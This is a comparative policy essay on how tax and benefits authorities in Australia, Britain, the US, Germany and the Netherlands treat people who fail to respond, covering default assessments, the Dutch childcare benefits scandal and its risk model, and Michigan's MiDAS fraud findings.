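Tom Hale, an invented self-employed tiler, files no return for the 2024–25 tax year. The building firms he worked for have reported paying him $180,000, his only income. He spent $110,000 on tiles, a van and a helper, so his profit was $70,000. The ATO has a record of the $180,000 but not of the costs.

It could treat all his sales as profit, or it could use a benchmark, which in this example puts tilers' costs at half of sales. The table applies the resident tax rates for that year and the 75 per cent penalty. It leaves out interest, the Medicare levy, sales tax and any offsets.

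| | Taxable income | Tax | Penalty | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No costs allowed | $180,000 | $47,938 | $35,954 | $83,892 |
| Benchmark costs of 50% | $90,000 | $17,788 | $13,341 | $31,129 |
| Tom replies and proves his real costs | $70,000 | $11,788 | $8,841 | $20,629 |

Tom's silence costs him more than $63,000 if the ATO allows no expenses, and $10,500 if it applies the benchmark. When the tax falls, the penalty falls too, but he still owes some penalty because he failed to file.

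Suppose he can find receipts for only $60,000 of the $110,000. If the assessment had allowed no costs and the court let him reduce it by the amount of his receipts, his taxable income would fall to $120,000 and his tax to $26,788. But the receipts don't help him against the benchmark assessment, because the ATO has already allowed him $90,000 in costs. He knows the estimate is still $20,000 too high but can't prove it. He would also need bank statements or similar records to show that he earned no more than $180,000, since after *Rigoli* he cannot simply accept the ATO's sales figure.

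### Britain, the United States and Germany

In Britain, Tom could solve most of his problem by filing a late return. When someone has not filed, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) can make a "determination" of the tax owed to the best of its information and belief. The taxpayer cannot appeal against the determination, but a return automatically replaces it, even if the taxpayer cannot yet prove the figures. The return must arrive within three years of the original filing date or 12 months of the determination, whichever is later. Tom would owe tax on £70,000 instead of £180,000 as soon as he filed.

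HMRC can then open an enquiry into the return. If it corrects the figures and the taxpayer appeals, he has to show that HMRC has overcharged him. Britain therefore postpones the taxpayer's burden of proof until HMRC has looked at an actual return and found a reason to doubt it. Most late filers will never face that burden.

In the United States, by contrast, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) normally cannot assess income tax from its own estimate straight away. It can prepare a "substitute for return" from the information it has, which often includes a trader's receipts but not the costs. It must then send a notice of deficiency, as it does after an unanswered CP2000. The taxpayer has 90 days, or 150 if the notice is addressed to someone outside the country, to petition the Tax Court before paying. If Tom missed that deadline, he could still send in a return and ask the IRS to reconsider,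 or pay in full and claim a refund, but he could no longer have a court decide before he paid.

American taxpayers usually bear the burden of proof as well, but the Supreme Court set a different limit on it in *Helvering v. Taylor* (1935), the year before *Trautwein*. If a taxpayer shows that the government's figure is arbitrary and excessive, the court won't enforce it merely because the taxpayer cannot prove the correct one. The Supreme Court returned to this limit in *United States v. Janis* (1976), after police seized an illegal bookmaker's betting records under a defective warrant and the IRS scaled up five days of bets to cover 77 days. The Court said that without the records this would be a "naked" assessment with no foundation, to which the usual burden might not apply. But it allowed the IRS to use the records and apparently accepted the scaled-up estimate as having enough foundation,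 so Janis lost.

*Portillo v. Commissioner* (1991) applied the limit to mismatched records. Ramon Portillo, a painter in Texas, reported about $11,000 in income from one contractor on his tax return, but the contractor reported paying him about $35,000. The IRS accepted the contractor's figure. A federal appeals court held that this was arbitrary because the IRS had done nothing to find out which amount was right. Portillo had almost no way to document that he had not received the other $24,000.

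Congress later wrote a related rule into the tax code. If a taxpayer reasonably disputes a third party's report in court and has cooperated fully, the IRS has to produce further evidence. But the taxpayer has to raise the dispute, so *Portillo* gives little protection to someone who never opens the letter. The same appeals court held in *Parker v. Commissioner* (1997) that the IRS had no duty to investigate payment reports that the taxpayers, who had not filed proper returns, did not deny.

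Section 162 of the German Fiscal Code requires the tax office to consider every circumstance relevant to the estimate, including those that favour the taxpayer. The courts require the result to be coherent, economically possible and reasonable. If the taxpayer has not cooperated, the office may choose a figure near the top of the plausible range, since the uncertainty is the taxpayer's fault, but it may not deliberately choose an excessive figure as punishment. An estimate that assumed Tom, a tiler, bought no tiles would be hard to justify. However, he would normally have only one month to object, and he would still have to file the return.

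Dutch tax law places a very heavy burden on taxpayers who have not filed a required return, because they must prove convincingly that the assessment is wrong. But there too, the inspector's estimate must be reasonable. Australia has a similar standard in a practice statement, but this is an internal instruction, which protects taxpayers less than a rule they can use to get an assessment reduced.

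| | How the taxpayer changes the estimate | Ordinary time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Objects and proves the right figure | Two years for most individuals, four for some other taxpayers |
| Britain | Files the missing return | Three years from the filing date, or 12 months from the determination if later |
| United States | Petitions the Tax Court | 90 days, or 150 if the notice is addressed abroad |
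| Germany | Objects, usually with the missing return | One month |
| Netherlands | Objects and proves the estimate wrong | Six weeks |

### When the taxpayer does not hold the evidence

There is a strong case for making a taxpayer like Tom disprove the estimate. He knew he had to file. He bought the tiles and could have kept the receipts, while the ATO would have to reconstruct a year of his purchases. If the ATO had to prove his costs before it could tax his profits, taxpayers with the worst records would get the lowest tax bills. His silence also differs from a benefit claimant's failure to answer an unexpected letter, because he missed a filing deadline before the ATO made any estimate.

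This depends on the taxpayer still having the records. Australian businesses generally have to keep theirs for five years, but the Commissioner has no general deadline for making a first assessment of someone who never filed. A trader could therefore have lawfully thrown away the receipts before the estimate arrived. Traders can also lose records through no fault of their own, in a flood or because a former business partner took them. Latham's remark about losing one's books is about people who find the loss convenient, but the burden falls on everyone who has lost them. An authority that has to make a reasonable estimate would at least allow typical costs for a trader whose records were lost in a flood.

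The argument fails more completely when the estimate comes from a third party's mistake. If a contractor enters Tom's tax number on a payment to somebody else, Tom has no records of the job because he never did it. The contractor has the invoice, the bank has the transfer, and the ATO can demand both. Tom's access to the facts is therefore no better than the ATO's, and probably worse. The easiest solution is for the ATO to ask the contractor once Tom disputes the payment, as Congress expects the IRS to do.

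For taxpayers who are ill, the time limit matters more than the burden of proof, because they may have the records but be unable to send them in time. A German taxpayer who missed the one-month deadline without fault can apply to have it reopened within a month of the obstacle ending, though normally not after a year. Britain allows three years, which will cover most illnesses, and after that HMRC can still grant relief if collecting the money would be unconscionable. The United States allows 90 days to petition the Tax Court, which is a short time for someone recovering from a stroke. The IRS tells taxpayers that the court cannot consider a late petition, but a federal appeals court held in *Culp v. Commissioner* (2023) that the Tax Court can excuse some late ones.

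### The 2026 letters on unpaid superannuation

In 2026 a dispute arose over letters the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) sent to employers about superannuation, the pension contributions they must make for their staff. Until June 2026 employers had to pay these at least quarterly. An employer who paid too little or too late had to file a statement and pay the "super guarantee charge", which includes interest. The ATO looks for such employers using payroll reports, pension fund data and employee complaints.

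*‘Aggressive’ SGC letters from the ATO come rolling in* (Tse, 2026) reports that the ATO headed the letters with a warning that, based on the employer's own data, the employer may have missed quarterly obligations. In one letter seen by the trade publication Accountants Daily, the ATO listed the quarters an employer had supposedly missed and told the business to file a statement for each. A restructuring adviser had seen more than 30 of these letters. *ATO faces the music over alleged incorrect SGC data saga* (Tse, 2026), published when a Senate committee questioned the ATO in October, reports that the letters warned owners they risked an audit unless they paid or proved the data wrong.

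Some employers had little idea what they were supposed to disprove. *Objection to requirement to lodge super guarantee statements* (Juliesa6, 2025), a tax professional's June 2025 post on the ATO's forum, says that the business had paid early every quarter and had receipts. According to the post, neither she nor the tax agent could find out by phone which employees or quarters the ATO meant. The ATO's letter gave the choice of filing or facing an audit, "which is terrifying the poor client". This is one side of one case, but the complaint is serious if true, because nobody can disprove a late payment without knowing which payment is in question.

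Other disputed letters may have been factually correct. *The ATO 'doesn't want to budge'* (Santhebennur, 2026) describes a Melbourne restaurant owner who admitted paying a little late because of cash-flow problems. Under the quarterly rules, late payment could trigger the charge even after the employees had received their money. His complaint is that the rule is harsh, so better data would not have helped him.

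Critics compared the letters to Robodebt. Both began with a computer finding a mismatch that the recipient had to explain, but the consequences of not answering were different. The letters warned employers of an audit, which is not an assessment. The ATO's *Have you fallen behind on your employer obligations* (2024) had similarly warned that the agency might need to review or audit employers who did not respond to earlier contact. There is no sign that an unanswered letter automatically became a debt. An officer would have had to take a further step, which could end in a default assessment because superannuation law allows one when an employer has not filed a statement.

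Replying could create the debt more directly than silence, because under the quarterly system an employer's statement took effect as an assessment. An owner who filed one to avoid an audit therefore accepted liability for the charge, even if the data were wrong. The ATO's *Super guarantee annual employer compliance results* (2026) reports 97,830 "prompts" to employers in the year to June 2026, which raised $467.3 million in charges, or about $4,800 per prompt. Roughly 12,050 audits and reviews raised $700.4 million, or about $58,000 each. The prompts seem to include letters of this kind, but the money they raised doesn't measure their accuracy, because it includes charges from employers who had underpaid and any from employers who hadn't but filed anyway.

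In its defence, the ATO said that it had sent such "nudge letters" for several years and that large sums were at stake for workers. It estimates that employers failed to pay $7.25 billion in superannuation for 2023–24, or 6.1 per cent of what they owed. In May, before the dispute, deputy commissioner Emma Rosenzweig said that the office would not act on every data mismatch under the new payment rules (Brownlee, 2026, *ATO clarifies compliance approach for incoming Payday Super regime*).

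The tax office also denied that AI was responsible. Second Commissioner Jeremy Hirschhorn told the Senate committee that the office had used what people would call AI "for decades", but that this was separate from its data matching. Santhebennur (2026), in *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*, reports that the office also said it does not use AI to make compliance decisions or determine what a taxpayer owes. Both statements may be true, but they don't answer the accountants' complaint. A payroll record can be matched to the wrong pension payment without AI, and an employer who receives the letter has the same trouble disproving it either way.

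On 17 November, Treasurer Jim Chalmers confirmed that the ATO had paused the letters while it improved its processes (Tse, 2026, *ATO claps back at ‘Robodebt’ allegations*). The pause did not cancel the charges already raised. Six days later, small-business owners rallied outside Parliament for a 12-month halt to enforcement against businesses that were dealing with the ATO about their debts (Barnes, 2026, *Small businesses rally against ATO crackdown*).

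For wages paid since 1 July 2026, employers have to pay superannuation with each payday, and an employer who ignores a formal assessment faces a penalty. The ATO's *What happens if you don't pay the super guarantee charge* (2026) explains that the charge is due on the day of the assessment. If the employer has not paid after 28 days, the ATO sends a notice to pay. An employer who still has not paid after another 28 days incurs a penalty of 25 per cent of the unpaid charge, or 50 per cent if they incurred the same penalty in the previous two years. The ATO cannot waive the penalty but must reduce it if it reduces the charge, so an employer with a wrong assessment still has a reason to dispute the original figure after the penalty arrives.

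## How much a missing reply costs: Dutch childcare benefits

Tom Hale's tax bill would have been too high, but it would still have been based on an estimate of his earnings. In the Netherlands, parents who could not prove the last few hundred euros of their childcare costs could lose a whole year's benefit, even if their child had been at nursery every week and the nursery had received nearly all its money. Until 2019, the benefits office reclaimed the full amount in such cases, and the courts allowed this.

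The office, called Toeslagen ("Benefits"), was then part of the national tax authority. Its demands left thousands of families in debt, often by tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

### From a monthly advance to a demand for repayment

Dutch childcare benefit covers a share of childcare costs, and the share is larger for parents with lower incomes. Parents pay the rest, known as the parental contribution. When parents apply, they estimate their income and the hours of care, and the office pays them a monthly advance. It calculates the final amount after the year ends. The claim continues automatically into the next year, so a parent who forgets to report shorter hours keeps receiving too much.

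*Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026), a report by the Dutch government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, describes how the office checks these claims. The office writes to a parent if the childcare provider has not supplied figures for the year, or if the provider's figures differ from the parent's by more than a set amount. The letter asks for the provider's annual statement and includes a reply form and return envelope. Parents who do not answer get a reminder, and those who answer incompletely get a letter marking what is missing.

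Staff who handle cases individually send the second reminder, known as the "stop letter". If the parent still does not reply, the office reduces the benefit to match the provider's figures, or to zero if it has no figures. It then reclaims any advances paid above that amount. Parents can object, and those who object in time need not repay while the office considers the objection.

Palmen (2026), the state secretary responsible for compensating the victims, gave parliament figures for the first two letters. The office sent an average of 193,000 request letters a year from 2007 to 2018, and 61,000 reminders a year from 2007 to 2017. On average, 87 per cent of parents replied to one or the other. The remaining 13 per cent, or roughly 25,000 parents a year, did not, although some of them replied later or by another route.

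### Losing €9,600 over €400

Nadia Visser, an invented parent, sends her daughter to a nursery for 2,000 hours in a year at €6 an hour, which costs €12,000. The benefit covers 80 per cent of this at her income, or €9,600, and she pays the remaining €2,400 at €200 a month. The office asks her to prove that she paid. She has bank statements for ten months, but she paid for July and August in cash and has no receipts.

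| | All or nothing | In proportion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs she can prove she paid | €11,600 | €11,600 |
| Benefit for the year | €0 | €9,280 |
| Amount to repay | €9,600 | €320 |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, she repays 24 times the amount she cannot prove. The nursery looked after her daughter and will not return its fees, so she has to find the money elsewhere. If the office finds the same gap three years in a row, she owes €28,800.

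The size of the gap makes no difference. Nadia would also owe €9,600 if she had lost a single €40 receipt, and so would a parent who had invented the childcare and kept the money. The estimated entitlement is zero in every case, even though the office may know from the nursery's figures that Nadia's child attended.

### People who could not get a payment plan

Parents who could not repay at once could normally get a repayment plan based on what they could afford. They paid for 24 months, and then the office stopped collecting the rest. If Nadia could spare €100 a month, she would pay €2,400 of her €9,600 debt.

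She would lose the option of a payment plan if an official decided that she had acted with intent or gross negligence. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, lists this label as one of the main parts of the government's hardline approach to fraud, because parents given it could not arrange payment plans. The office could then collect the full debt by seizing wages or withholding other benefits.

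In November 2020 the government told parliament that staff had often applied the label wrongly. It also passed on a warning that, to clear a backlog, staff had for a time been told to give the label to everyone who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, without looking into the case. The audit service investigated such thresholds in *Grensbedragen O/GS en MSNP* (2021).

Such a threshold would have made the all-or-nothing rule doubly harsh. Nadia would be far below it if she owed the proportionate €320, but she would count as grossly negligent if she owed €9,600, even though the two figures differ only in how the office calculates the debt.

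### The risk classification model

Most of the 193,000 letters a year followed from a simple comparison of two sets of figures. From 2013 the office also used a statistical model, called the risk classification model, to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefit its staff should check. It had trained the model on earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. The inputs included the applicant's income, family circumstances, and whether they were a Dutch national.

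The model gave each application a risk score, and officials manually reviewed those with the highest scores. They asked the parent for documents such as contracts and proof of payment, and the office could withhold the money in the meantime, but a high score did not itself set the benefit at zero. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials received no explanation of why the model had given an application a high score. They therefore had no specific concern to raise with the parent and were more likely to ask for a broad range of paperwork.

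Checking one group more often can do a lot of damage even if officials then apply the same rule to everyone they check. Suppose one parent in five has a gap in their paperwork, whatever their nationality, and loses the benefit if checked. If officials check 10 per cent of applications from foreign nationals and 2 per cent from Dutch nationals, 20 in every 1,000 foreign parents lose their benefit, compared with 4 in every 1,000 Dutch parents. If the office then trains the model on these results without allowing for the different rates of checking, foreign nationality will look like a sign of error.

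In July 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority reported three violations in the office's use of nationality. The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities that it should have deleted in January 2014, and in May 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. It had also used nationality as an input to the risk model until October 2018 and to look for organised fraud until February 2019. The authority judged the last two uses discriminatory as well as unlawful. Foreign applicants need a right of residence to receive the benefit, but the office could check that without treating their nationality as a sign of risk.

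In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for these violations. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority another €3.7 million over a separate blacklist, on which tax officials had recorded signs of possible fraud by more than 270,000 people.

### Investigations of whole groups of parents

Some of the best-known cases in the scandal came from a team called CAF, not from the risk model that people often blame for all of it. CAF targeted childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud. Officials selected an agency and then treated its customers as suspects. In the case known as CAF 11, the office stopped payments to several hundred families and reclaimed what it had already paid them.

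Officials called their approach "80/20". They assumed that about 80 per cent of the parents were cheating and accepted that the other 20 per cent would suffer too. On that assumption, stopping payments to 300 families would wrongly hit about 60 of them. Parents could lose the money without missing a letter, because the office could stop payments before asking them for evidence.

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the CAF 11 parents in August 2017. Auditdienst Rijk's *Toeslaggerelateerde CAF-zaken* (2020) later compared other group investigations with that case. The audit service's findings and those of an official advisory committee, also published in March 2020, showed that the problems extended well beyond one agency.

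### Why the courts agreed until 2019

Two readings of the law produced a debt like Nadia's. Under the first, parents were entitled to benefit only if they could prove that they had paid all the childcare costs for the year, so a parent who did not prove €400 of them was entitled to nothing. Under the second, the office could not reduce the debt, even if repayment would ruin the family, because a provision said that a person who has to repay benefit owes the full amount.

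The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted both readings for years. A parent could therefore object on time, find a lawyer, explain the missing receipt and still lose the entire benefit.

Small contributions mattered because parents who pay part of the bill have a motive to check the hours and the price. Some childminding agencies had offered care without any contribution, leaving the state to pay for whatever they invoiced. Refusing benefit for the unpaid costs alone would have dealt with much of this problem, but the all-or-nothing rule also took away benefit for costs that parents could show they had paid. Civil servants at the Ministry of Social Affairs warned in August 2013 that full repayment was a harsh penalty for uninformed parents.

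On 23 October 2019 the Council of State changed its position and held that the office could grant benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid, and had to weigh the consequences for the parent before reclaiming the full amount. Parliament had not changed the provisions in the meantime. In 2021, after reviewing its own cases, the court acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

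### What the parliamentary inquiries found

The 2020 House of Representatives inquiry examined what ministers had known. The use of nationality in risk profiles was outside its remit. Its report, published on 17 December, concluded that "for years, parents never had a chance" because the office, the legislature and the courts had all breached basic principles of the rule of law. Parliament had passed rigid legislation without a hardship clause, the office had handled claims in bulk with little regard for individual circumstances, and the courts had enforced the rules more ruthlessly than the law required.

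A second inquiry, by the House of Representatives, examined fraud policy across the benefits system and held 40 public hearings in autumn 2023. Its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), concluded that the government had stopped distinguishing between fraud and mistakes. People who made errors in the complicated information they had to supply faced large repayments and fines, as if they had cheated.

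That report also criticised "business cases" in which the money expected from recovered benefits helped to justify more checks. This gave agencies a reason to look for fraud even where there was none. An all-or-nothing rule strengthens the incentive, because a check that should bring in €320 brings in €9,600. The inquiry warned that the underlying patterns persisted, and recommended a right to personal contact with officials and the eventual abolition of the benefits system.

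### Compensation based on the parent's account

The government decided in 2020 to compensate the parents. It expected several thousand victims, but more than 68,000 people came forward and about 44,000 received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Recognised victims get at least €30,000 and can claim more if their losses were greater. Their children also receive money, and the family gets help with debts and other problems.

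A parent can qualify because the office acted with bias, because the system was too harsh, or because of a wrongful label of intent or gross negligence. In a letter to parliament in July 2026, Ministerie van Financiën (2026), the finance ministry, listed five signs of bias:

- stopping the benefit without an individual assessment
- asking the parent for too many documents
- subjecting the parent to a "zero tolerance" investigation
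- failing to ask for more information when something was missing
- refusing or reducing the benefit over the slightest irregularity

Officials could find the first of these signs if the office had cut the benefit because a parent had not replied, but could no longer show that it had asked the parent for information at least twice. Many parents said they had never received a letter. The compensation agency generally had no copies to check, so it believed them.

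According to the state secretary for taxation, Eerenberg (2026), this policy came about because officials assumed that the records of the automated mailings were incomplete. They assumed this because staff who handled individual files had kept no central record of letters and replies. Eerenberg says that treating non-receipt of a letter as a ground for compensation was a political choice with broad support in parliament.

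This reversed the burden of proof. In the original checks, parents lost if they had no receipt, but now the state lost if it could not produce a letter from ten years earlier. That was a reasonable way to treat people whom the state had wrongly accused of fraud, especially since the state was responsible for the poor filing. But it was also bound to benefit some people who had received every letter and ignored them.

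The scheme now has its own response deadlines. Most parents had until 31 March 2026 to claim for additional losses, and another 286 applied in the following two months. Officials can still accept a late claim if there was a good reason for the delay. Parents in one long queue also received a personal card at home and then had to choose between two quicker routes. The ministry planned to place those who had not chosen by 1 September 2026 on a route called MijnHerstel, so a parent who misses the card stays in the scheme and keeps the claim. Parents placed on that route could still switch under certain rules.

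### The 2026 dispute over the letters

On 15 June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 compensated parents had not been victims. These parents had received €30,000 or more because the office had supposedly stopped their benefit without sending a stop letter. NRC relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments, and on internal emails and memos. According to NL Times, NRC's sources said that officials had warned from the start that many of these parents did receive such letters, but that those in charge had blocked the use of the records.

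Payments of €30,000 each to 20,000 parents would total at least €600 million. The ministry does not plan to calculate how much it paid wrongly or to reclaim any of it, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). NRC also reported that the extra cases had delayed help for the real victims.

Palmen acknowledges that staff had doubted before 2024 whether so many letters could have gone missing, and that one warning concerned records of letters sent in a particular period. She says a concrete report of a usable database arrived only in the summer of 2024. The ministry then asked the audit service to examine it.

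The auditors checked the records of 130 parents who had received compensation because the office had cut their benefit for non-response. The database had a dated record of a request letter for all 130 and of a first reminder for 129. The remaining parent had sent an incomplete reply and received a letter about the missing information. The auditors found no sign that the post office had returned any letters. Separate records of printing and mailing orders supported the database entries, though the evidence for 2007 to 2009 was less clear.

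This is strong evidence that the automated mailings worked. It does not directly show whether the office sent the stop letters, because staff sent those individually and the database did not cover them. But the compensation agency's test was whether the office had asked at least twice, and the request letter and first reminder already meet it.

The sample cannot confirm NRC's figure of 20,000, because the auditors deliberately chose parents whose compensation was mainly due to non-response and did not measure how common such cases were. The ministry does not know either, because the compensation agency never systematically recorded the underlying reasons. It can say only that about 34,000 parents qualified on the ground of bias in at least one year.

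In the sample, "non-response" also covered parents who had replied or said they had. Of the 124 parents for whom the agency could not prove it had made sufficient requests, ten had sent in information that was in the database. About a third of the 130 parents in the sample had told the agency that they had replied to letters.

Of the 130 parents in the sample, 56 had formally objected for the year in question. Auditdienst Rijk reports that just over half of these cases ended with the parent repaying an average of €4,000. Nine objections failed or were inadmissible. The remaining parents, about 15, ended up with nearly the same benefit as they had received in advance, so the original cut had been almost entirely wrong for them. The other 74 parents never objected, and the letter records cannot show how much benefit they were really entitled to.

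### The ministry's reply

The Ministerie van Financiën (2026) presented the audit to parliament on 6 February 2026. It said that the records appeared correct and complete and that using them earlier might have changed the conversations with parents, but that all final decisions would stand. In July the ministry rejected NRC's account as incorrect and incomplete.

Palmen argues that nobody can tell from the records alone whether a parent was a victim. A parent may have been treated with bias in another way, and the harshness of the system is a separate ground. The only reliable method would be to repeat every assessment, including the interview with the parent, which she refuses to do because it would cause great distress and delay. Palmen has some standing to speak for the parents because, as a lawyer at the tax authority in 2017, she advised in an internal memo that it should compensate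 the CAF 11 families.

Her argument gives good reason to doubt the precision of NRC's number, but she goes too far in saying that the records show only that a standard letter went out. The auditors found that the database also contained replies sent on the official form, which two people had entered separately. Palmen herself thinks it implausible that the office lost replies to these mailings on a large scale. The records do miss some parents who answered in other ways, such as by taking their papers to a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them properly.

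The state now uses the records to assess new applications and in objections, appeals and civil cases. By the end of June 2026 it had relied on them in eight civil cases. In each, it had compensated a parent for non-response and then found that the office had sent request letters.

The district court for the central Netherlands ruled on one of these cases on 24 June. The children of a compensated mother had sued for more money. The family had already received €718,250. The court accepted the letter records as evidence and found that the state had not acted unlawfully, because the office had asked for proof and received no response. Eerenberg points out that the court did not rule on whether the mother should have counted as a victim, which is a matter for the administrative courts. The children can still appeal.

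The mother had never objected to the original demands and had repaid them over eight years. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* (2026), a summary of NRC's reporting, adds that she apparently thought this was reasonable. Her silence is weak evidence of that, since she may have lacked the documents.

### Proving years later that someone had a chance to respond

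To show that a parent had a fair chance in 2009, the office would need evidence that it sent the letter, that the letter arrived, that the parent could have understood and answered it, and that no answer came back. The database is good evidence that the letter was sent and fairly good evidence that no answer came back. The absence of returned post is some evidence that the letter arrived, but a letter can also lie unopened at an address where the parent no longer lives. The parent's memory is often the only evidence of whether they could have understood and answered it.

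The auditors also could not establish who could alter the database between 2007 and 2019, because the retention period for that information had expired. In October 2025, fifteen employees could change entries, and nobody could trace a change to a particular person. The auditors saw no reason to suspect tampering. Their evidence was strongest where several departments had kept separate records that matched.

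The timing limited what anyone could do with the discovery. The audit came out in February 2026, after the compensation agency had finished nearly all the individual assessments, which it did before the year began according to the government's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). In September, Ceulemans proposed an immediate end to compensation and support without prior checks (*Motie van het lid Ceulemans over per direct stoppen met financiële compensatie*, 2026), but by then most of the decisions about who was a victim were final.

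Better filing could have prevented much of this dispute. From 2018 the office put a copy of each letter in the parent's own file. When the auditors sampled parents who had received compensation for non-response, they could include only three for 2018 and none for 2019, so they filled the rest of the sample from earlier years.

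## What a missing reply is taken to prove: Michigan unemployment benefits and UK Child Benefit

The Dutch benefits office cut a parent's benefit because proof was missing, whether or not anyone thought the parent was lying. Two other authorities drew a factual conclusion from the missing reply. Michigan's unemployment agency concluded that people who did not return a questionnaire had committed fraud. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), which pays Child Benefit in the UK, concluded that parents who did not answer its letters had left the country. The British conclusion is much more plausible than the Michigan one, but HMRC has not published how many parents it judged to have left or how often it was right.

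### From a wage mismatch to a finding of fraud

In October 2013, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what people had told the agency while claiming benefits. If the two did not match, it sent the person a questionnaire.

According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, claimants who had chosen to deal with the agency online had 10 days to reply, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, the agency found that they had "knowingly and intentionally" misrepresented or concealed information. The judge called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, Fast Enterprises, coded.

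Replying did not always help. Some of the multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant also said that any mistake was unintentional, and the software could not assess intent.

The mismatch could come from averaging, as it did in Robodebt. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency to spread a person's earnings evenly when the employer had not responded and the claimant had not given credible figures. Someone who found a job late in a quarter could then seem to have hidden earnings from the weeks before the job started. Khadija Cole, one of the plaintiffs, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. She cited it as evidence that the agency had spread her income evenly.

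The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was less than $500, and four times the overpayment otherwise. Someone the agency thought it had overpaid by $1,000 therefore owed $5,000, including the repayment. The finding became final if the person did not protest within 30 days. The agency then demanded the money with interest and took the person's tax refunds and, if those did not cover the debt, part of their wages.

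CSG had advised the agency to make clear on the questionnaire that replying was not voluntary. The agency instead adopted a new form that did not give the facts behind the accusation and dropped the old warning that a missing reply would lead to a finding of fraud. The officials in *Baxter*, the prison discipline case, had at least given such a warning. A Michigan claimant who ignored the form may have thought it unimportant.

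### Notices in old accounts and at old addresses

The agency often accused people long after they had stopped claiming benefits. Teddy Broe collected benefits in 2013, and the agency ruled against him in July 2014. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he told the agency that he had missed its messages because it sent them to his online account, which he no longer used. The agency took his tax refunds in May 2015 and at first rejected his appeal as late. That November it decided in his favour and returned the money.

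Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. Ten months later the agency posted a questionnaire on her online account and emailed her to check it. She did not answer, and in May 2015 the agency charged her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Michelle Davison had asked for paper letters, but one came back as undeliverable. When she phoned in December 2014 and gave a new address, the agency did not resend the questionnaire, and two weeks later it issued another finding of fraud against her.

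Some of these accounts had been used more than the plaintiffs remembered. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), a judge in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that someone had checked Cahoo's account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings. Cahoo also admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, so she may have seen the notices and forgotten them. Even then, her silence would not be an admission of fraud, because the same court had found in 2021 that the forms did not adequately tell people that the agency was accusing them of it.

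Kristen Mendyk's case shows why a wrong payment is poor evidence of fraud. She had moved and did not answer the questionnaires sent to her old address. She later conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. The agency wanted $9,355 back and added a $22,702 penalty. During her bankruptcy in 2017, she signed a settlement admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. The settlement removed most of her debt, so her admission is weak evidence of what she had intended when she filled in the forms.

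### How many findings the state reversed

The 93 per cent error rate often quoted for MiDAS comes from a review of 22,427 cases, in which reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives the rate beside a total of 53,633 cases that the system had flagged as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state had reviewed only some of those cases, so the two figures cannot be multiplied to conclude that about 50,000 accusations were false. The Associated Press (2017) confirms that the 93 per cent applies to cases that the computer had decided by itself.

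The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged for suspected fraud but in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and overturned 6,872, or 47.5 per cent, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The averaging of quarterly wages was a reason for 72 per cent of the reversals.

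The lower rate suggests that human involvement helped, though staff may have handled different kinds of cases. The rate was still very high. Staff applied the same logic trees as the software, and under those rules an unanswered questionnaire counted as fraud.

In August 2017 the agency announced the results of a wider review, covering more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them and was refunding $20.8 million. This review probably overlaps with the earlier ones, so adding the totals together would count some cases twice. A reversal removed the accusation of fraud but did not necessarily show that the original payment had been right. Still, the agency now thought that most of these people, all of whom had let the appeal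 deadline pass, had not committed fraud.

The system had technical problems besides averaging. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records the Detroit Free Press obtained pointed to a fault in importing data into the $47 million system. As a result, the system often accused people without all the information it needed. It could not distinguish information missing from its own records from information a claimant had hidden.

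### Bauserman and Cahoo

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency announced a federal court settlement that made the change binding. Michigan also passed a law against finding fraud solely from discrepancies that a computer identifies.

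Grant Bauserman, who brought the main class action, protested online before the deadline after the agency told him in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. The agency still took his tax refund the following June, before dealing with the protest. In September it read what he had sent and declared its decisions "null and void", and it later repaid him.

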